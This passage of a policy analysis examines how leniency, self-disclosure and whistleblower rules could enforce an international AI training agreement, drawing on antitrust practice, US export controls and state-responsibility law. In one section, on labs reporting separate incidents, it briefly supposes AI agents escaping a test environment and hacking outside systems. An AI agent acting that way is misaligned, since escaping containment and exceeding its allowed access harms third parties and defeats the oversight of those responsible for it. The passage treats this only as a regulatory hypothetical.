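A lab that confesses during the run gives up the 1,000 it hopes to gain, but once the model exists, the lab could take the benefits first and then confess to cancel the penalty. Immunity should therefore require the lab to surrender the profits and every copy of the model. Some gains will be impossible to take back, such as what the lab's researchers learned or what the model helped them invent.

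For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest larger rewards for earlier reports, and the same principle makes sense for labs. A lab could get full immunity if it reports before a run passes the limit, and less as the run grows. Reports should still earn something after the run is finished, because a lab that knows where the copies are, or who else has them, can help inspectors contain the damage. That information could earn the lab a lower penalty, though not immunity.

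### Declarations of completeness

Penalty plus requires a deadline after which a violator's failure to report a second violation counts against it. In antitrust cases, that deadline is the sentencing for the first cartel. An AI agreement could instead use a declaration of completeness, in which a lab or state affirms that it has listed everything it must report.

Baker and colleagues borrow the distinction between correct and complete declarations from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and checks declarations for both. If a lab described every listed cluster accurately but left one out, its declaration would be correct but incomplete, and penalty plus would punish the omission.

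Scher describes a way to obtain such declarations from labs, in which five or more employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that no banned research is active or planned. The method is based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires American chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher regards the method as cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

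An AI agreement could combine amnesty plus and penalty plus. After inspectors find a first violation, the lab would have perhaps 60 days to search its operations and submit a signed list of any others. The lab would receive amnesty plus for the violations it listed and a heavier penalty for any it left out that inspectors later found. The signatures would make it harder for managers to claim afterwards that nobody had searched.

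Signing a false statement also gives signatories a new reason to keep quiet, because they have personally committed an offense. The authority could counter this by sparing the first signatory who corrects the statement. It should also let labs correct their declarations, in return for a smaller discount, so that a false denial does not bind two labs together as it does in Marx and colleagues' model.

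An AI agreement should allow more room for honest mistakes than the Division's version of penalty plus does. The draft treaty requires complete registers within 120 days. Its authors expect states to register clusters of more than 1,000 chips by the tenth day, but they expect that registering the smallest covered clusters could take until the second year. Early registers will therefore have gaps even in states that try hard to comply. The heavier penalty could apply at first only to clusters of more than 1,000 chips and extend to smaller ones later.

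### How US export controls treat disclosure

American export controls, which cover advanced AI chips, already combine a penalty for failing to disclose violations with a reward for reporting others. According to Arnold & Porter's *Non-Disclosure of Export Controls Violation May Now Constitute an "Aggravating" Factor* (2023), Matthew Axelrod, head of enforcement at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, announced the penalty in a memo of April 18, 2023. BIS would treat a company's deliberate failure to disclose a significant possible violation as an aggravating factor.

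The reward is less familiar. Steptoe's *A Carrot and a Stick* explains that if a company reports another party's significant violation and the tip leads to an enforcement action, the company earns credit in any future case against it, even over unrelated conduct. This links two separate cases, as amnesty plus does, but the company reports someone else's violation and may earn the credit before it has done anything wrong.

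Such a rule would suit the AI supply chain, where a chip distributor might notice that a customer's orders make no sense. But a lab could report a rival's violation and then commit its own, knowing that its penalty would be reduced. An AI agreement could prevent this by limiting the reduction to violations that took place before the tip.

Both parts of the memo survived in a final rule of September 16, 2024, which gave the earlier policies the force of law, according to Steptoe's *BIS Promulgates Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies of Critical Importance*. Thompson Hine's *BIS Enhances Its Enforcement Discretion, Revamps Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* notes that the new aggravating factor covers only a "deliberate decision" to stay silent. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Encourage Self-Disclosures* adds that reports about others now count as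 exceptional cooperation if they lead to an enforcement remedy. The rule also gave BIS more discretion to impose higher penalties, and the lawyers writing for NYU Compliance & Enforcement still advised companies to weigh each disclosure carefully.

The BIS rule is broader than penalty plus because it applies to a company's first violation as well as later ones. But it covers only violations that someone deliberately hid, while the Antitrust Division can also penalize a company that searched for a second cartel and missed it. The BIS standard would be fairer to an AI lab that overlooked a small experiment, but inspectors would have to prove that someone had decided to hide the experiment, which may be difficult without a witness.

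BIS also has a separate system for minor disclosures, introduced in June 2022, and resolves most of them within 60 days, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. By the time of the 2023 memo, the number of disclosures had not changed much. A fast track may therefore do little to encourage confessions, but it could keep small ones from taking up time that inspectors need to look for large projects.

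Criminal cases follow different rules, which became more generous in 2026. The Justice Department's department-wide disclosure policy replaced the one its National Security Division had used for export offenses (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026, *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*). A company that meets the new policy's terms can now expect to avoid prosecution. The earlier presumption was a non-prosecution agreement without a criminal fine, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control*.

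Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, report that the first company to benefit still faced a $36 million civil penalty from BIS for related exports to a party in China. Troutman Pepper Locke concluded from another case, the Exyte settlement, that BIS will penalize even companies that come forward if the violation involves a major policy concern, such as semiconductors. The firm warned that tougher treatment of self-disclosure could lead companies to deal with problems internally instead of disclosing them. An AI lab deciding whether to confess would face the same uncertainty, unless one authority could settle all the penalties at once.

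### Two labs that report separate incidents

Labs may also disclose accidents. Suppose two developers each report that their AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked other systems, and a regulator then opens a formal investigation of each.

The companies' disclosures are ordinary self-reporting. The incidents are separate and the companies share no secret, so neither has to fear that the other will confess first. An investigation would not in itself be a punishment for coming forward, since the Antitrust Division also investigates cartels whose members have applied for immunity. Other labs would care more about whether reporting had lowered any eventual penalty. If it hadn't, they would have less reason to report their own incidents.

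The regulator could also offer each company a lower penalty in its current case for reporting another serious incident that the regulator doesn't know about, and warn that it will treat any it later discovers more severely. The offer would be most useful for incidents that never left a company's own network. If an agent hacks an outside system, the victim may notice and complain, but probably only the lab's staff will know if it breaks the rules inside the lab.

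## Whether a state-directed AI lab should count as a ringleader

A state-directed lab is an AI developer that breaks an agreement on the orders or under the control of its government. Members of a price-fixing cartel are usually companies of the same kind, so prosecutors can compare their roles directly. A lab and its government are harder to compare because they have different kinds of power. The government can withdraw the lab's license and jail its managers, but it may have nobody else who can train the model. Which of them led the violation depends on how it began and who pressured whom.

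### Four ways a lab and a government can break an agreement

Suppose a government orders a lab to train a model above the agreed limit and threatens to revoke its license if it refuses. The lab is the target of coercion here. The threat would satisfy even the demanding British definition, since a lab without a license has to leave the market. The government chose the project and can overrule everyone else in it, so it is also the driving force. The lab's smaller share of the blame would help it too, because American prosecutors consider an applicant's role under Type B. A lab that obeys gladly, without any threat, is no victim, but it is still not the leader if the government set the goal, the budget and the schedule. (American antitrust law has a separate defense, foreign sovereign compulsion, for companies whose governments force them to break it.)

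The idea may instead come from the lab, whose chief executive tells ministers that a rival country must be cheating and offers to build a hidden cluster if the state pays. If the ministers agree, nobody has coerced anyone, and under the current American test, proposing the scheme first does not make the lab a leader. If the lab then runs the project while the government funds and hides it, both have decisive roles and both stay eligible. The lab's share of the blame is the only factor that clearly counts against it. But if the lab later wants to stop and the ministers threaten its managers, the government becomes a coercer, at least under the European rule, which also covers forcing a member to remain.

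A lab with state backing may also press foreign labs to join. It might tell a smaller lab abroad to lend its chips to a secret run or lose its supply of new ones. This threat is credible if the larger lab's government issues the export licenses. The larger lab has then coerced another party and is probably also the driving force. If its government told it to make the threat, both are coercers, and the American wording makes no exception for a coercer that acted under orders. But a lab that only offers a foreign partner cheap computing is at most a leader.

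Finally, a government may divide a project among several of its own labs, so that one prepares the data, another supplies the chips and a third writes the training code. Each lab may know only its own part. The government is then uniquely situated, like the paving company that visited its small rivals one by one. Among the labs, only a lead lab that manages the rest might also be uniquely situated.

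The Antitrust Division wrote its tests for companies, so the entries in the table are inferences.

| Case | Did the lab coerce anyone? | Did it lead? | Its share of the blame | Immunity for the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government orders an unwilling lab | No | No | Low | Yes |
| Lab proposes, government adopts | No | Jointly | High | Probably, if it confesses before an investigation |
| State-backed lab presses foreign labs | Yes | Probably | High, or somewhat lower if it had orders | No |
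| Government directs several labs | No | No, except perhaps a lead lab | Low to moderate | Yes, but for only one of them |

### When a lab's act is the state's own

If the law treats the lab's conduct as the government's, a rule that excludes the lab might exclude the state too. The standard rules on this are the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, drew up. They are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Four of the articles could make a lab's conduct the state's:

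- Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as a lab inside a defense ministry.
- Article 5 covers a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while it is doing so.
- Article 8 covers private people or groups who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Article 8 is the most important for a private lab. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that any one of instructions, direction or control is enough on its own, as long as it relates to the particular conduct that broke the rules. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák likewise argues that the article contains three separate standards. A government that orders a banned run is therefore responsible for that run, even if it has no other influence over the lab. But if the government orders a lawful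 run and the lab secretly exceeds the limit, the government is generally not responsible for the excess under this article.

State ownership of a lab is also not enough to make the lab's conduct the state's. The Commission cites a state-owned oil company that had in effect seized private property. The seizure did not count as the state's act because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct it. By the same reasoning, a banned experiment would not count as the state's act just because the government owned shares in the lab, but a secret run would if the government used its shares to force it through the board.

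If the lab proposes the run and the government tells it to proceed, the government has given instructions, so Article 8 applies from then on. If the lab had already started, Article 11 makes the government responsible for the earlier work to the extent that it adopts that work as its own. The government cannot avoid responsibility by passing a law that requires the run, because national law is no defense to breaching an international obligation.

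The Articles treat the state as a single legal person. If a leniency rule did the same, four labs inside one ministry would count as one violator, and no lab would have to fear that another would confess first. To make a government's labs compete to confess, an AI agreement has to let each lab apply for leniency separately, even where all their acts count as acts of the same state.

### How much control is enough

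The hardest cases are those in which a government supports and supervises a lab but is not known to have ordered the banned run. International courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group before the group's conduct counts as the state's own.

In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but not for everything the contras did. Heavy subsidies, and even general control over a highly dependent force, were not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the violations.

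The appeals chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal rejected that approach in *Tadić* in 1999. It required only "overall control" of an armed group, meaning that the state helped plan and supervise the group's operations as well as financing and equipping it. The International Law Commission pointed out that *Tadić* concerned an individual's criminal responsibility and which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible for the group's acts. The International Court of Justice returned to effective control in its *Bosnia Genocide* judgment of 2007. It found that Serbia was not responsible for committing the genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its separate duty to prevent it.

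The table applies the two tests to a lab, assuming that the lab is not an organ of the state and that the government has not adopted its conduct. The overall control column extends *Tadić*, which required specific instructions when a group had no military organization. The tribunal in that case might therefore not have applied its looser test to a company.

| What the government did | Effective control | Overall control |
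|---|---|---|
| Paid for the lab and supplied its chips | Not the state's act | Not the state's act |
| Also helped plan and supervise the lab's work, with no proof that it directed the banned run | Not the state's act | The state's act |
| Ordered or directed the banned run | The state's act | The state's act |

Suppose the agreement denies immunity to ringleaders, and the lab in the second row pressed a foreign lab into a secret run. Under the overall control test, the lab's leading role is also the state's, so the state cannot get immunity either, even if its ministers learned of the run late and wanted to report it. Under the effective control test, only the lab is barred, and the government can still apply even though it funded and supervised the lab.

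Under the overall control test, inspectors therefore lose a well-informed confessor. The effective control test rewards governments that keep their orders vague and unwritten, and the lab that may hold the best proof of those orders has no reason to hand it over. One compromise would keep the effective control test but require a government that funds and supervises a lab to prove that it did not direct the run. The United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act*, which reprints the Commission's commentary on one state's control of another, mentions that dependence may be relevant to the burden of proof in that setting.

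The effective control test would not clear the government altogether. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids each state to conduct banned training runs or to permit them anywhere in its jurisdiction. A government that knowingly let the lab go ahead with one would still be in breach, much as Serbia was. But it would have failed to enforce the ban rather than led the violation, which is a weaker reason to deny it immunity.

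The Articles attribute a lab's conduct to the state but not the reverse, so an agreement can bar a government from immunity without barring the lab that obeyed it. Because the Articles deal with responsibility for wrongs and do not cover credit for confessions, the agreement should state explicitly that immunity earned by a lab does not protect the government that directed it.

### When one state directs or coerces another

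A government may want to hide a training run in another country that has spare electricity and few inspectors. If it works through that country's government, two further articles apply.

Article 17 makes a state responsible when it directs and controls another state in committing a violation. According to the United Nations text, the state must exercise actual operational direction and domination over the wrongful conduct. Influence, encouragement, oversight or an unused power to interfere is not enough. The directing state must also know the circumstances, and the conduct must be something that would be wrongful if that state did it itself. Because the AI agreement doesn't bind a state outside it, such a state could direct a member's banned run without being responsible under this article.

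Under Article 18 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that knowingly coerces another into a violation is responsible even if the same act would have been lawful for the coercing state. The Commission calls the coercing state the "prime mover" and the coerced state its instrument, which is close to the American idea of a cartel's driving force.

The weaker state can still be responsible for a breach that another state directed. It cannot plead superior orders, and it must refuse a direction that would put it in breach. Force majeure, an irresistible force that makes compliance materially impossible, may excuse it, but the commentary describes such cases as exceptional. Most host governments would therefore face a penalty and have reason to value immunity. They may also know where the cluster is and who ordered it, so an agreement should keep them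 eligible for immunity. The directing state cannot use its partner's enthusiasm as a defence.

### Who could confess

A company seeking immunity in the United States has to confess as a company, which a lab under government control could hardly do. Its board, which may include officials, would have to approve the confession. Its lawyers would have to gather evidence that the government has probably classified, and its staff would have to keep answering foreign inspectors' questions while living where their own police could arrest them.

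Immunity from other states' penalties gives a lab little reason to confess if its own government would retaliate. Suppose the government pays the lab 50 for the run, and the lab would lose the 50 and owe 100 if inspectors found it. If confessing means giving up only the 50, the lab does better by confessing once the chance of detection passes one in three. If the government would also close the lab for confessing, and closure would cost it 200, the lab does better by staying silent even if detection is certain. A corporate confession is more plausible from a lab with directors, money and records abroad, or from a foreign lab that joined under pressure.

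In most cases, that leaves the staff to report. People do report on governments. In the sample that Beri and Baker studied, 43% of the cases concerned government bodies, and a fifth of all cases came from intelligence. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons, which might also move people who fear what a secret AI project could produce. But half of the whistleblowers first raised the problem inside their own organization. In a state-directed lab, that would alert the government before any inspector heard of the run. The sample is also 73% American, so it is weak evidence about countries where reporting is more dangerous.

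The chance that someone reports the run depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 200 people know and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If the agreement denies immunity to the 20 most senior and they stay silent as a result, the chance falls only to 59%, though inspectors may lose the best evidence. If the government instead limits the project to 20 people, the chance is about 10%.

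Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives whistleblowers more protection than a general promise of asylum. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, along with relatives and close associates who are at risk. States must offer travel documents and coordinate safe transit. Confidentiality contracts cannot block a report, and mistreating a whistleblower violates the treaty.

The government that ordered the run is the least likely to honor these duties, so other states have to provide the protection. Ideally, they would get the family out before the government learns who talked. The United States has done similar things before. A 1949 law let it admit up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Beri and Baker recommend S visas as a comparable route for foreign AI whistleblowers,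 along with witness protection for those in serious danger.

Interviews need similar care. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would question researchers, and a researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. If that state ordered the run, the researcher would be speaking in front of the ringleader. Staff of state-backed labs should be able to be interviewed privately, preferably abroad.

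The draft bars retaliatory legal action against people who make reports, but it does not promise immunity to an engineer who reports a training run they worked on. American antitrust enforcement offers immunity and rewards through separate programs, which Pillsbury's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* compares. An electrician who wired a hidden data center may need only money and a safe way out, but the engineer who wrote the training code also needs immunity. Scher and colleagues are wary of rewards because governments may see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

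### Orders from above as an excuse

People have a somewhat better claim than states to be excused for following orders. The Nuremberg tribunal's charter let orders reduce a punishment but not remove responsibility. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, accepts orders as a defense to war crimes only if the person had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. It treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately seek superintelligence at humanity's expense. If states did so and kept the existing rule on orders, following orders would never excuse such a researcher.

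A generous excuse would also weaken leniency, because people who face no penalty have no use for immunity. The engineer in the earlier example would gain 5 from the run and regards prison as a loss of 100. The table shows how likely detection must be before the engineer does better by confessing with immunity, if every colleague stays silent.

| How the law treats orders | Retaliation costs 50 | Retaliation costs 10 |
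|---|---|---|
| No excuse | 52% | 14% |
| They halve the penalty | Never confesses | 27% |
| They excuse the engineer fully | Never confesses | Never confesses |

The figures depend on the engineer believing in the threat of a penalty. A government that ordered the run won't prosecute people for obeying, so the threat has to come from other states. It matters to engineers who travel, keep money abroad or expect a change of government. For other engineers, protection and rewards would have to provide most of the incentive.

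Scher proposes that leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offense "even if directed by a superior". His precedent is a 1973 directive in which the CIA director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration would help staff refuse an official acting alone, but it would be little help if the leader who made it had secretly approved the project.

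Punishing an engineer who could neither refuse nor leave would be harsh. An agreement could accept orders as an excuse only from people who report the violation at their first safe opportunity. Staff would still be penalized for staying silent, unless they never had a safe opportunity to report. Inspectors would have to judge what was safe, and they should give staff the benefit of the doubt, since a few harsh decisions could deter others from reporting.

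### The case for treating the lab as a ringleader

The best argument for excluding the lab from immunity is that it may be the only party that penalties can deter. A powerful government can veto a finding against itself or endure sanctions. A lab has investors, foreign customers and suppliers that it cannot replace. It may also have the only team able to do the work, in which case the government could not proceed if the lab refused. Knowing that they can never get immunity gives the lab's managers more reason to resist at the start, while they still can.

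Excusing labs that acted on government orders would also invite abuse. A lab that wanted to break the agreement could ask a friendly ministry for an order and produce it when inspectors arrived. The order would prove that the government was involved, but not whose idea the project was.

These are good reasons to punish labs, but not to make them ineligible for immunity. An eligible lab that stays silent or confesses too late still faces the full penalty. Excluding a lab makes a difference only if it would otherwise expect to win immunity, and a lab under close government control has little chance of that.

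Excluding the lab from immunity would also let its government use it as a scapegoat. Ministers could order a training run, wait until inspectors were close to discovering it, then report the lab as a rogue ringleader and claim immunity for the state. The lab would have documents to contradict the ministers, but it could not use those documents to win immunity before the government did.

A lab that asks for its own orders is a harder problem. An agreement could consider who proposed the project and whether the lab ever objected, and offer such a lab a reduced penalty instead of immunity. Some labs would then not confess, but labs would be less able to rely on an order for protection. The argument for full exclusion is strongest where the lab used state power against foreign labs, because it chose victims outside its government's control who can still confess and describe the threats.

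### Four designs compared

The table shows which organizations could get full immunity under four possible rules. It uses the American definition of a ringleader, under which joint leaders stay eligible, and assumes staff can apply separately unless they coerced others or led the violation themselves. The lab acts on its government's orders in the third column of cases, while the labs in the fourth are willing.

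| Rule | Government orders an unwilling lab | Lab proposes, government adopts | Lab presses a foreign lab | Government directs several labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | State, lab | State, lab | State, both labs | State, labs |
| Coercers excluded | Lab | State, lab | Foreign lab | State, labs |
| Ringleaders get a reduction only | Lab | State, lab | Foreign lab | Labs |
| Directing state excluded | Lab | Lab | Both labs | Labs |

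Having no ringleader exclusion keeps the most potential confessors, but it is the least fair option, because a government could force its lab into a violation, report the violation first and leave the lab to be punished. It also deters governments least, because a government that expects to control the timing of the confession can plan on immunity from the start. Requiring the government to surrender the model would limit what it gains but would not remove the injustice to the lab.

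A rule that excludes only coercers from leniency is easier to apply, but a government that has to threaten a reluctant lab would lose its eligibility, while one whose labs never dare to refuse would keep it, even though it may be the more dangerous violator.

Excluding the directing state from leniency, rather than the lab, better matches who is responsible. The people and labs under a government could gain by exposing it, and the government could not get ahead of them by confessing first. But the rule would leave a lab eligible even after it had coerced foreign labs, so it needs an exception for such labs. It also offers a government no leniency for reporting its own project, even if new leaders discover what their predecessors did and want to end it.

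That second weakness matters most when there are only two parties. If the parties are a government and one lab, excluding the government from leniency means the lab only has to worry about its own staff reporting first. If two states run a secret project together and one directs it, the other can stay silent without fearing that the director will confess.

A reduced penalty for the leader would restore some of that fear. In the earlier example, two firms faced a 10% chance of detection and a fine of 100. Here, states A and B replace the firms, and A is the ringleader. The table shows how likely B's confession must seem to A before A does better by confessing too.

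| Reduction for A if it confesses first | Suspicion of B that A needs |
|---|---|
| None | A never confesses |
| 50% | 71% |
| 75% | 48% |
| 100% | 17% |

This works only if A's report ends B's chance of immunity. Otherwise B can safely wait for A to report and then claim immunity itself. The agreement should make an exception if A coerced B, because A could otherwise force B into the project and then end B's chance of immunity by reporting first.

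The best of the four rules is therefore to exclude the directing state from immunity but keep its lab and staff eligible. A state that reports itself would get a substantially reduced penalty, and a lab that coerced outsiders would get no immunity. The exclusion and the reduction would change little for the United States and China, because each could veto any finding against itself under Scher and colleagues' draft. For those two countries, the rule's value would depend almost entirely on whether staff could safely reach the other side with their families and evidence.
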